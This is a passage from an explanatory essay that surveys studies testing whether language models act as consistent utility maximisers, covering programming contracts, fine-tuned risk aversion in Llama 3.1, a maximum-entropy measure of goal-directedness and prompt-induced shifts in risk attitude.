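One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor would donate. A maximiser that expects no money to reach the pandas has no reason to write a better essay. The models did write worse essays when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promise altogether. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers picked, and that training could make the essays worse even if the models had no belief about where the money would go.

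A developer may also be pleased with this result. A professional translator can care about some charities and still do equally careful work for every client, and training may teach models to do the same. The models' preferences may therefore still affect what they do in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also acknowledge that they didn't test the most advanced models. Still, their results undermine the inference that a model with a consistent ranking has a goal it works towards in everything it does.

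### Acting on a goal in the prompt

Models behave much more like maximisers when the prompt specifies what to maximise. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts, with a prompt that set the goal of maximising profit. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

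An expected-utility maximiser should accept a contract whenever the contract's chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much the agent has already earned. For each level of earnings, the researchers found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all of each model's decisions.

At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good, so

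$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

The researchers can use this equation to work out the utility function one dollar at a time. Suppose the threshold is always 60%, and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1 at 1. With earnings of $0, the equation gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so losing a dollar has a utility of −1.5. With earnings of $1, it gives 0.6 × u(2) = 1, so $2 has a utility of about 1.67. The second dollar adds less utility than the first, so the agent is risk-averse. Every model Barkan and colleagues tested had a utility function that rose with profit and showed some risk aversion.

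The models' decisions fit their own probability estimates, but that didn't make them profitable, because they were all overconfident. If a contract earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, a model that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents per contract. If it succeeds only half the time, it earns nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. To make either model a better maximiser, an engineer would need to improve its probability estimates more than its decision rule.

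The consistency test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers fitted each threshold to the same decisions they used to measure its accuracy, and a very low threshold will fit any model that accepts nearly every contract, whatever its reasons. The models also gave the probability just before the decision, in the same reply, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the problem before estimating their chances.

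The result still shows that a language model can pursue a goal consistently throughout a task. That goal came from the prompt, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models would seek profit when asked to do something else.

### Installing a chosen utility function

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, can also put a goal into the model's parameters. Buchanan and Foster used it to give a model a utility function of their choice. They described preferences over investments by

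$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Before fine-tuning, all twelve of their models had a positive β, between about 0.003 and 0.011.

Suppose that investment A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and investment B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 35. The term in brackets is 136 for A and 1,325 for B. If β is 0.0001, A is worth 5.99 and B is worth 9.87, so B is better. If β is 0.0045, A is worth 5.39 and B is worth only 4.04, so A is better.

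The researchers used these two values of β as targets for separate copies of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. For each pair of investments, they calculated how strongly the model should favour one letter over the other:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

Training then adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between this target and the model's actual log odds. In the example above, with κ = 1, the model should choose A about 79% of the time if β = 0.0045 and about 2% of the time if β = 0.0001.

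Buchanan and Foster tested the fine-tuned models on pairs of investments that had not appeared in training, and estimated β from the answers.

| Target β | Recovered β | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 99.9% |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 99.4% |

The recovered values are close to the targets. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but according to its standard errors, both fall slightly outside. Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated the bias between identical options. With the higher β, however, the model was more sensitive to an irrelevant third option than the original model was.

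This shows that a small, local as-if maximiser is easy to make, but the researchers also made the problem easy. They had a formula for utility, the prompt gave each option's risk and return, and the model had only two actions to compare. A programmer could write the same formula in a few lines of code and get the right answer every time.

Fine-tuning a model to have a particular attitude to risk would be more useful than a short program if that attitude carried over to situations that no formula covers, such as advising a family on whether to sell its house. Buchanan and Foster didn't test this. They leave open whether the preferences they measure persist when a model reasons at length or faces choices outside investing.

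### Measuring goal-directedness

Consistency and the pursuit of a goal are different properties, and a measure of one can miss the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of goal pursuit called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

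Their example is a mouse in a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves left or right. To test whether it is after the cheese, we imagine agents that want the cheese but differ in how reliably they go towards it. For a utility function U, such an agent takes action d in situation s with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

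Here β measures reliability, not risk aversion. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the best action. For a single choice among n actions, the goal-directedness of the real mouse is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big]$$

where the average is over what the mouse actually does.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best imaginary agent does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

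A mouse that always turns left is consistent, but it scores 0 for pursuing cheese, because assuming that it wants cheese does not help predict its movements. Repeating the same test many times would not reveal this, since the mouse would turn left every time. Researchers have to move the cheese and see whether the mouse changes direction.

The score depends on which goals we consider. The mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 if we allow a utility function that rewards turning left. MacDermott and colleagues can search a class of utility functions when the goal is unknown, but a class broad enough to include every habit would bring back the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function. Their measure always gives a score of 0 for goals that a system can't affect. It also treats a mouse that always runs away from the cheese as fully goal-directed, since its behaviour is just as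 predictable from the location of the cheese.

An extension of the example shows the difference between pursuing a goal in one context and pursuing it everywhere. A mouse that always goes to the cheese in a white room and always avoids it in a black one scores 0.69 in each room. If the mouse visits each room equally often and we score both rooms together, using one utility function for cheese, it scores 0 because it goes towards the cheese half the time.

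MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only on small problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried another approach that they could extend to a language model. They first trained a classifier to tell high-reward behaviour from random behaviour in small simulated worlds. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, some with feedback on every word and others with feedback on only one or ten words, and trained a classifier to use the models' internal numerical values to tell these copies apart. This classifier also worked on models fine-tuned with different data. They treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for training towards distant goals, but a classifier can detect how a model was trained without showing that the model has a goal.

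### Changing the context

Changing the prompt can change a language model's fitted utility function. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to take on an emotion before offering it gambles. The model never gambled when the prompt called for even mild fear, and it gambled more when the prompt called for anger, even when gambling lost money on average. Under fear, ρ fell below 1, so the same network valued each extra dollar less than the one before. Changing the network's internal values directly, without mentioning emotions in the prompt, had similar but milder effects.

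Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models were substantially less consistent on budget tests after prompts gave them roles such as "economist". Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. That is sensible for a company that wants a reliable forecaster, but such a test can't show whether the model has the same utility function as a forecaster and as an economist.

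Someone could reply that the model has one goal throughout, to do what the prompt asks. A model that turns down gambles because the user wants it to act afraid would then be consistent even if it accepted the same gambles under a different prompt. This would explain much of how models respond to instructions, including the plea for effort in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. It doesn't explain why an irrelevant third investment changes the relative odds of choosing the other two. Following instructions is also a very different goal from the fixed rankings of world states that worried many early writers on AI risk, though it could still be dangerous if someone gave a capable model harmful instructions.

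Prompts that leave the goal open are a better test of whether a model has a utility function of its own. Given such prompts, all of Buchanan and Foster's models, including two versions of Qwen3, were risk-averse when they answered with one letter. Tak and colleagues' smaller Qwen3 was almost risk-neutral when it reasoned first. The models and gambles differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model with one fixed attitude to risk should show it whether or not it reasons before answering.
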